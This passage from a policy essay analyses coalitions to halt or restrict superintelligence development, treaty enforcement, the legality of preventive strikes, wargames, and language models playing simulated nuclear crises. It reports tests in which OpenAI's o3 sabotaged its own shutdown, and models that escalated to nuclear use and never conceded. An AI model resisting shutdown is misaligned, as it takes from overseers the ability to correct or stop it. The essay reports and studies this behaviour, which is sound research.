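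Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and approve human-level AI only when its developers can show that they control it. He expects that once the United States and China have each done this on their own, they will have an interest in "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into doing the same. His alternative to the democratic bloc is therefore also a coalition against newcomers, but one that includes China.

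### An American-Chinese halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty for such a coalition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years, so the halt has to cover countries that never sign the treaty.

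The draft bans new AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires inspectors to approve and monitor runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone who owns more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, must keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their theoretical speed, they would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations.

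These limits would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit could produce capabilities that take about 80 times as much computation today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient, and forbids members from funding, hosting or teaching such research anywhere.

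An Executive Council would run the agreement by consensus. The United States and China would be its only members at first and could add others. Countries that joined the agreement would get access to supervised chips, and MIRI suggests that richer members help poorer ones with the costs. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services.

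Article XII covers what happens if a state tries to build superintelligence anyway. Members would normally begin with sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for changing the government. The other members promise not to retaliate, but the target may never have signed the agreement, in which case it would have made no such promise.

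The article makes no exception for a state with nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues compare the danger of one outsider building a superintelligence to a mass nuclear exchange. A government that agreed might accept a serious risk of nuclear war to stop such a project, but one that disagreed would regard the article as reckless.

Sabotage also requires targets that members can reach. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests an early agreement not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines. States would deliberately leave their AI projects exposed while keeping their nuclear forces hidden. A government that signed would have to trust that its rivals could tell a forbidden project from a permitted one before attacking.

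Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* describes how the two governments could get there in stages, starting with promises not to use AI to attack targets such as critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials, give notice of large training runs, and later negotiate limits. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing planned in 2026 resembles one of these early steps, but neither government is obliged to take the next one.

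### Middle powers against the leaders

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which have economic and diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI. They could ally with one of these superpowers and hope that it wins the AI race and then respects their independence. Under a proposed treaty, they would instead work together to stop anyone, including the two superpowers, from building superintelligence.

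The treaty would take effect when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The population threshold, about 1.6 billion people, is harder to reach. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have fewer than 800 million, so the coalition would need India or several other large developing countries, and India has already signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration.

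Coalition members would stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country broke agreed limits on AI research, all members would impose the same penalties together, moving from targeted sanctions to embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. Acting together spreads the harm from any retaliation among them. In an extreme case, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

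Proponents hope that a superpower would eventually see more advantage in joining the coalition than in racing, which would isolate its rival. But the coalition would have limited time to achieve this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding what it needs, but superpowers could probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A government that expected superintelligence sooner than that might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at dominance.

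Nuclear weapons would not help much with enforcement. Britain or France could threaten a nuclear response to dangerous AI research, but the threshold for a response would be vague and carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Unlike sanctions, a nuclear response also could not start small.

The research organisation Forethought advises middle powers to bargain instead. It argues that the United States needs their chips, factories and diplomatic support to compete with China, so they should offer this help in return for access to frontier AI, and be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses. They could strengthen their position by building data centres and investing in the leading AI companies. Later they might demand "kill switches" that let them disable American data centres if the United States cut off their access.

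Forethought also advises middle powers to keep a nuclear second-strike capability. This is meant to improve their bargaining position when they ask for the final safeguard, a superintelligence built to refuse any order to attack or subjugate them. It is not meant to stop American AI research. Among the democracies Forethought has in mind, only Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and Britain's submarines carry American-made missiles.

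That safeguard would be extremely hard to secure. The promise would not be binding if the United States could retrain the AI, replace it or destroy its data centres, so the United States would have to give up control permanently. Forethought compares checking this to predicting who would win a civil war. The earlier bargaining seems more practical, although it works only while the middle powers still have something the United States needs.

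### A pooled project

Countries could also build advanced AI together. A worldwide project would put the necessary computing power under shared control, so no member could use it to dominate the others. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending the halt they propose, but they don't think such a project should begin until researchers know much more about controlling superintelligence.

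A smaller version would pool the resources of a few allies. In an interview introduced by Tom Reed, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks a group of allied democracies should build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, which would be about 0.4% of a combined GDP of $30 trillion. Forethought doubts that middle powers could catch up with the United States.

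Coalition members can share the cost more easily than they can share control. The country that hosts the data centres could seize them, and any member that copied the model's weights could leave and run the model on its own chips. Splitting the hardware between several countries would reduce the risk of seizure but give more people a chance to steal the weights.

Members of a pooled project can refuse to share their models, but pooling alone does not stop an outsider with enough chips from building its own. The project would need something like the MIRI draft's inspections and penalties to be the only one of its kind in the world.

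| Plan | Early pressure | Stronger pressure | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic bloc | Deny chips and chip-making equipment | Isolate adversaries while offering the benefits of AI | Military superiority and mutual defence |
| American-Chinese halt | Deny chips; sanctions and visa bans | Cyberattacks; seize chips | Military strikes on AI hardware |
| Middle powers | Limit trade in AI goods and services | Sanctions, embargoes, then full isolation | Force, claimed as self-defence |
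| Pooled project | Withhold the shared models | None without a wider agreement | None without a wider agreement |

### Three hypothetical entrants

Suppose a small state without nuclear weapons wants frontier AI, has to import its chips, and smuggles in 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million. At half speed, these would reach the MIRI draft's limit in 23 days, but a run of 10^27 operations, a thousand times that limit, would take them 64 years. Denying the state more chips would therefore keep it far from the frontier. But if training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after four years the same chips could match that larger run's capability in less than ten months. Chip denial would therefore only delay the state unless research were limited too.

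The democratic bloc could keep American chips from this state but could not stop China from supplying it. The middle powers could not stop either superpower from doing so. Under the American-Chinese halt, both superpowers would refuse to supply it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons in the later years of the Cold War. Collective dominance should work best here, because the state depends on the members and can't play them off against each other. A pooled project could offer the state access to its models, which might be all the state wanted.

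An entrant might instead be rich and make its own advanced chips, but have no nuclear weapons. Sanctions would hurt the coalition too if members bought those chips. The democratic bloc, the middle powers or a pooled project would do better to recruit the state. The MIRI draft would similarly allow states with particular leverage over AI to join the Executive Council. If the state refused and kept building, the United States and China could probably destroy its data centres without facing nuclear retaliation, but they would be attacking a major trading partner and perhaps an ally of one of the two.

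The last entrant is a great power with secure nuclear forces. The democratic bloc expects only to slow such a state. If the middle powers isolated it, its government might accept the losses. The American-Chinese coalition could deny it chips and try to sabotage its AI project, but a military strike might start a nuclear war.

To illustrate that choice with invented numbers, suppose a coalition member would lose 1,000 from either nuclear retaliation or an AI catastrophe. It thinks the entrant's project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a strike has a 50% chance of stopping the project, so a strike prevents an expected loss of 50. If the chance of nuclear retaliation is 5%, the expected loss from retaliation is also 50, and the member is indifferent. If the chance is 20%, that loss is 200, and the member should hold back. But if it thought the project had a 50% chance of causing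 a catastrophe, a strike would prevent an expected loss of 250, and it should attack even with a 20% chance of retaliation.

| Plan | Small state that imports chips | Rich state with its own chips | Nuclear-armed great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic bloc | Joins, buys from China or goes without | Worth recruiting | Slowed for a few years |
| American-Chinese halt | Kept far from the frontier | Admitted, or stopped at high cost | Slowed; a strike risks nuclear war |
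| Middle powers | Isolated unless a superpower helps it | Worth recruiting | May accept isolation |
| Pooled project | Offered access | Worth recruiting | Can join or build its own |

Nuclear deterrence therefore stops the last step of these plans more reliably than the earlier ones. It does little to stop export controls and may not prevent a cyberattack. Whether it stops even the last step depends on what the coalition's members believe. They should not risk nuclear war just to keep their lead, but they might if they expect extinction otherwise.

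Free riding could also prevent a strike. Retaliation would fall mainly on whichever state carried out the strike, so the United States and China might each wait for the other to do it.

The MIRI draft would be hardest to enforce against the United States or China. They are the only two members of the Council, so there is no larger coalition of equals to punish either one. If one violated the agreement, the other would have to threaten sabotage on its own, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but with better inspections.

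### Verification and cheating

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject negotiated limits altogether. Arms inspectors can count missiles, but one AI model can help lawyers, biologists and hackers without any visible change in what a country owns. (Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, as they disclose.)

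Scher and colleagues would avoid most of this problem by monitoring hardware instead of a model's purpose, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips made in very few factories. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Their draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and gives a country only 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site.

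Dodge and Hochberg can point to a great deal of smuggling, but their own proposal, like a halt, requires somebody to know where the chips are. They want the United States to deny China and its partners chips, cloud access and expertise. A halt needs much better enforcement, however, because a policy meant to preserve a lead can tolerate more mistakes. Blocking 90% of a rival's imported chips leaves it with a tenth of them. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching each of ten secret superintelligence projects, the chance of catching them all is only 35%.

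Their other main objection is that China would cheat while American courts made American companies comply. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. Other governments knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond, so detection alone isn't enough. This is a serious warning for any of these plans, including denial. Article XII is meant to address the problem by having members agree on the response in advance, but they would still need the will to carry it out.

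Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China wants limits because it is behind. This is a fair point about incentives, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead under their halt. A country that feared an uncontrolled superintelligence more than Chinese competition might still give up its lead. Dodge and Hochberg don't dismiss that fear, and they describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when explicitly told to allow it. Denying chips to China would not stop an American model from behaving this way.

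They also cite estimates that the West's hold on key AI inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. If that is right, denying China those inputs gives the United States a chance to prepare for China having comparable AI, but doesn't prevent it. Dodge and Hochberg also use Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, as a warning, because some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. Amodei's 2024 plan used the same programme as a model for sharing AI's benefits. The bloc could reduce the danger by selling access to its models without handing over the weights or chips, although its partners would then depend on it more.

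### Members under pressure

A coalition can lose members even if nobody cheats. The United States could threaten middle powers one at a time and offer each a private deal. To keep its members, the coalition would need a penalty for leaving that exceeded the value of the deal, and a penalty that high would discourage countries from joining. Shared fear might work better, because a government that expected any superintelligence to end its independence would have little reason to accept a temporary exemption from tariffs.

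Withdrawal is a particular danger for the MIRI draft because its members would hold most of the world's AI chips. A state would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and help to dismantle its capacity to build superintelligence before it left. It would still be subject to Article XII afterwards. A small state might comply with these terms, but the United States or China could refuse. MIRI acknowledges that if members doubted they could stop a state from racing to build superintelligence, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

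The democratic bloc has a different weakness. The countries it needs most are the ones that Forethought advises to keep open the option of siding with China. The threat of doing so would protect them from American neglect, but the United States might respond by moving chip production home, which would weaken their position in the long run.

### The legality of preventive force

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept force against a danger that may appear years later.

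The MIRI draft and the middle-power treaty both rely on self-defence to justify strikes. Training an AI model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense, and the government involved may intend no harm. Supporters can reply that lawyers wrote the rules on self-defence for armies, which give some warning as they gather. A superintelligence might give none, so waiting until an attack was imminent could make defence impossible. This is a reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that the law already permits such strikes. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran and the strikes of June 2025, but these show only that states sometimes carry out such attacks.

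The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that states which break the ban on force usually claim self-defence, so a looser definition of self-defence would be easy to abuse. If suspicion of dangerous AI research justified an attack, a government could cite that suspicion to attack a rival's ordinary data centres. Article XII's public statement and later review would help, but the target would already have lost its hardware.

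Force could also undermine the treaty. Under international law, an agreement is void if one state obtained another's consent by threatening illegal force, and the Carnegie Endowment finds the prohibition on such "gunboat diplomacy" highly effective. A country that joined because it feared an airstrike might later have good grounds to say it was never bound, so sanctions are a safer way to recruit members.

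Security Council approval would remove most of these legal problems. It requires nine of 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. An American-Chinese coalition would include two of those five and might win approval for action against a small state. Russia could veto action against itself or a partner, so the coalition would mostly fail to get approval in the same cases where nuclear deterrence would stop it anyway.

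### Shared danger or preserved rank

Coalition members will always describe excluding other states as a safety measure, and some will be sincere. Outsiders have to judge their sincerity by how the coalition treats its own members.

The clearest sign of a coalition's motives is whether its members accept the limit they impose on others. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would stop training larger models too, which makes it fairer in this respect than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose five recognised nuclear states kept their weapons. A state that only wanted to stay ahead would give up a lot by agreeing to this. The democratic bloc would deny chips to its adversaries while its own companies continued to build, so an outsider would reasonably conclude that staying ahead was part of the purpose. Amodei answers that an authoritarian lead is itself the danger, because AI could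 make repression permanent. That may be sincere and even correct, but it means Beijing could not convince the bloc that it was safe without changing how it governs.

Outsiders should also look at a coalition's terms of entry. A coalition worried about a shared danger should welcome anyone who accepts its inspections. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes great powers that trade exclusive access to AI for a smaller country's resources or factories and shut their rival out of that country's market, terms that have little to do with safety.

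Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions once researchers had a record of solving the control problem over many years and governments had strong safeguards against misuse. But the United States and China would decide when that had happened, and either could block an amendment indefinitely. They would also keep most of the existing chips and could go on using their existing models. The agreement could therefore preserve their privileged position after the shared danger that justified it had passed. The draft schedules review conferences every three years, where other members could object but would have no power to change anything.

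An outsider also needs a way to check that members obey their own rules. The MIRI draft gives all the monitoring data to the United States and China and lets either veto an inspection, including one on its own territory. Other countries would mostly have to rely on each of the two to expose the other's cheating. This is a reasonable safeguard while they remain rivals, but it would fail if they secretly agreed to build superintelligence together.

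## Wargames, simulations and survey experiments

Researchers have tried to learn how governments might behave under pressure by putting people, and more recently AI models, into invented crises and recording what they choose.

Wargames, simulations and survey experiments can show that an outcome is possible by producing it. They can also show which considerations change people's choices, especially if researchers randomly assign groups to different versions of the same crisis. But they can't show how likely a real government is to strike. If players launch a nuclear attack in one game out of five, the 20% depends on the rules, the scenario and the players, who don't face the consequences of a real attack.

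### Human wargames

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team picks up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator decides the results, and a dice roll usually determines whether the final AI is safe.

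In "quite a few games", the bloc that was behind used cyberattacks or military force to try to stop the leader from finishing. China was more likely to attack when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. In the games where this happened, the threat of sabotage had not deterred the leader, although under the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction it should have. The threat may have worked in other games, where a leader that held back for fear of attack would have looked cautious.

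Coalitions mostly followed national lines. The players running China and its technology company often sat at one table and planned together, although nobody had told them to. The American government team had to spend its early turns persuading companies to join it.

Agreements between the two blocs were much harder to reach. The blocs often negotiated near the end of the game, when time was short, and usually failed. When they did sign an agreement, one side often broke it, and the game could end in cyberattacks or fighting. The best results came from years of trust-building and strict verification. The facilitators also came to believe that a deal had to guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments.

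This fits the commitment problem, but games may exaggerate it because they have a last turn. No periods follow that turn, so δ, the weight on the future in the cartel model, is zero and players always gain by cheating. Real governments have no scheduled last turn, though a government that expected its rival to finish a superintelligence next month might act as if it had one.

The games provide almost no evidence about third parties. Early versions included other teams, but teams with neither advanced AI nor authority over a company that had it could do little and rarely changed the outcome. The later game left them out, so the two blocs had no newcomer to exclude.

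The evidence is also weaker than 43 games would suggest. It rests on the recollections of three facilitators, who filled in report forms for only 17 of the games and published no count of how often players attacked. They had designed the game, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and they decided what each action achieved. The game reduces military strength to a single score, so it does not test whether a secure second strike would have deterred the attackers.

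The RAND Corporation's exercises give a closer view of how officials might reason. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised an American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

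The participants' advice depended largely on two beliefs. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action and were more willing to consider steps that might destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about the safety of humanity than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

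The outcome in models of an AI race depends on the same beliefs. But nobody played China in the exercise, so it could not show whether Beijing would have accepted an understanding or attacked. Predd and colleagues also summarise the reasons people gave for the advice, but do not count how many people gave each kind.

RAND's other published exercises are less relevant to the question. In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), the attackers are rogue AI agents rather than a rival state. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026) proposes, among other measures, monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, which a coalition against newcomers would also need to do. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of such simulations,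 so the published ones may not be typical.

In the human wargame closest to a disarming strike, from 2023, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command network during a tense crisis. Many used it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that in one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. Most did not, as deterrence theory would predict when nobody can be sure the hack will work, but one government acting like the minority would be enough to start a war.

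### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the early Cold War. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, 21 in total.

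Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, a random accident could push a side's action up to three steps higher, and only that side knew it was an accident. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a threat to a regime's survival. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

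In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of limited nuclear use. The figure may overstate how often nuclear weapons exploded, because a threat to destroy cities ranks above a limited strike on the list. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one, and the other two happened when accidents escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2.

None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

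This seems to contradict deterrence theory, which expects the danger of nuclear war to make both sides careful, but the scoring probably explains much of the contradiction. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides launched all-out attacks on the same turn, so a player could launch first and win without facing retaliation. The game therefore left out most of the damage a surviving enemy would do, which is D in the first-strike inequality.

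Some of the instructions also encouraged attack. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that failing to act meant certain destruction. A model that strikes under those instructions is acting on the premise it was given, and deterrence theory would predict the same choice.

The rules did not force every game to escalate, though. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use in 40 turns. In a different scenario, two copies of Claude fought a nuclear war that was over in seven turns. Each side's threats were credible, but this made both escalate faster instead of backing down. Payne takes this as evidence that credible threats can speed up a conflict, which is plausible but rests on one game.

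GPT-5.2 seemed to do much better with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, the chance of all six wins falling in the deadline games would be about 3%. That is suggestive, but this was the most striking of many patterns Payne examined, so chance is a more plausible explanation than the 3% implies. As Payne acknowledges, the deadline games also used different scenarios with higher stakes, so either the deadline or the stakes could explain the change. The last-turn problem from Intelligence Rising may also have contributed, since restraint brings no future reward when the game is about to end.

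GPT-5.2's losses fit balance-of-resolve theory. It lost to opponents that expected it to show restraint, even though it had the larger nuclear force. In the scenarios about a rising and a declining power, models also behaved much as preventive-war theory predicts, and in every game a player argued for acting before the balance of power shifted. Because the models were trained on a great deal of strategic writing, their behavior may repeat the theory rather than independently confirm it.

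Two earlier studies, both from 2024, tested older models. According to Payne, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, and Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

An AI model could influence the people who decide on nuclear war, even though nobody proposes to let a chatbot make the decision. Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon gives AI in nuclear operations a fairly low priority. But the Pentagon already uses AI for intelligence analysis and planning, including in recent operations in Iran. If a model overstates an enemy's willingness to back down, the error could reach a president in an ordinary briefing. Officials would need to test any model they planned to use in simulated crises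 both with and without deadlines, because good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to the other.

### Automated retaliation

A state that fears a disarming strike can try to make retaliation automatic. The Soviet system Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, was partly automatic. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost communication with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final choice.

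Automation makes a state more likely to fire the missiles that survive an attack, though it does not help them survive. The earlier attacker with a 95% chance of complete success needed a prize of only about 6 when it saw a 10% chance of retaliation, but it needs about 48 if automation raises that chance to 90%. Automation could appeal to a weaker state because software and a few bunkers cost much less than a fleet of submarines.

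The argument works only if the attacker believes in the system. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable in three survey experiments, with 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 in early 2024, and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Everyone read a vague warning, then an explicit threat of a nuclear strike on Britain and other European countries, which either Putin or an AI system would carry out. Members of the public saw one version, and the MPs saw both in random order.

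In the first public study, people thought nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely if the system was automated. Automation also raised the share strongly opposed to defying the threat from 11% to 20%. The second study left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

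| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO defies it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more credible than Putin's own, yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for backing down from a machine. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) later states that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, which is a fair summary of the first study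 but too strong for the MPs.

The results support Schelling's idea that a state can gain by giving up control, though only weakly among the people closest to power. They fit less well with the view that offensive nuclear threats aren't credible when both sides can strike back. Even after a vague warning, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about a third, although Britain could retaliate. The survey is limited as evidence of what MPs would do, because answering it is much easier than voting to abandon an ally.

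The main limitation is that Russia's threat in the scenario protects a conquest. Most people would already believe a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on Russia, so automation might add less to their belief in Russia's will to carry it out. It might add more to their belief in Russia's ability to retaliate after losing its leaders, which the experiments did not test. If automation changed an attacker's estimate as little as it changed the MPs', the required prize would barely change.

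The dangers of automating nuclear launch decisions are much clearer than the benefits. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. A fully automated system might have launched missiles in response. People supervising such a system may trust it too much or have no time to correct it, and nobody has data from a real nuclear war to train or test it on.

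Hackers are another risk. An enemy could try to disable the system before attacking, and a third party could try to trigger it to start a war between others. Disconnecting it from the internet would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, since the Stuxnet cyberattack reached an isolated Iranian nuclear plant.

A state considering automation has to compare these risks with the attacks that automation would prevent. If the system adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war, it has to lower the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack by more than that to make nuclear war less likely overall. A state that already has submarines at sea probably can't gain that much. A state that expects to lose its whole command network in the first few minutes of an attack might, but its government would be deciding in fear and without a reliable estimate of either number.

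Schwartz and Horowitz list the United States, China, France and Britain as having committed to limiting automation in nuclear command. They do not list Russia, which inherited the Soviet Perimeter system.

### A test of a coalition against an entrant

None of these studies directly tests whether powerful states would combine to keep a newcomer from acquiring what they have. Intelligence Rising has no newcomer, the Two Moonshots exercise has only an American side, and Payne leaves alliances and crises with more than two parties to future work. The surveys ask about one threat from one country.

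A direct test would need at least four teams: two leading powers with secure nuclear forces, an entrant trying to build advanced AI, and a supplier that makes chips. The leaders could share intelligence about the entrant, ask the supplier to cut it off, sabotage its project or bomb it. Either leader could also secretly help the entrant in order to gain an ally against the other.

The researchers would randomly vary whether the entrant has nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, and whether its AI threatens only the leaders' influence or everyone's survival. Each condition would apply in half the games.

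Simple payoffs would let the theory make a definite prediction. Suppose each leader starts with 100 points and loses 20 if the entrant succeeds. Cutting off the entrant's chip supply lowers its chance of success from 80% to 30%, which saves each leader 10 points on average. The leaders lose 5 points each if they cut it off together, but a leader acting alone loses 15. Coe and Vaynman's model of collusion would therefore predict that they cooperate.

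Bombing the entrant would gain the leader 6 points by removing the remaining 30% chance, but the leader would lose 2 points by doing it. If the entrant has nuclear weapons, there is also a 10% chance that it retaliates and the leader loses 90 points, which is an expected loss of 9. The table shows the leader's expected gain from bombing after it has cut off the chips.

| | Entrant has no nuclear weapons | Entrant can retaliate |
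|---|---|---|
| **Success would cost a leader 20** | +4 | −5 |
| **Success would cost a leader 80** | +22 | +13 |

If players follow these incentives, a nuclear deterrent will protect the entrant only when the entrant's AI threatens the leaders' influence but not their survival. The interesting results would be departures from the table, such as leaders refusing to cooperate because they distrust each other, or refusing to bomb a nuclear state even when the payoffs favour it.

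Several design choices would avoid the problems of the existing studies. The researchers should pay players for their own points and not for finishing first, because a prize for first place would make a partner's gain a loss for the player. Retaliation should take points from the attacker even after the attacker has won. The game should end at a random time so that nobody can plan for the last turn. It should usually continue after the entrant has failed, so that the researchers can see whether the leaders then turn on each other. Referees should apply written rules without knowing what the researchers expect.

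The test would also need about 84 games, half with a nuclear-armed entrant and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of bombing from 60% to 30%. That is roughly twice as many games as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising reported from four years of play. Language models could first play thousands of games to find badly written rules and promising variations. People with experience in government should then play the final version, because the models' willingness to use nuclear weapons may not match theirs.
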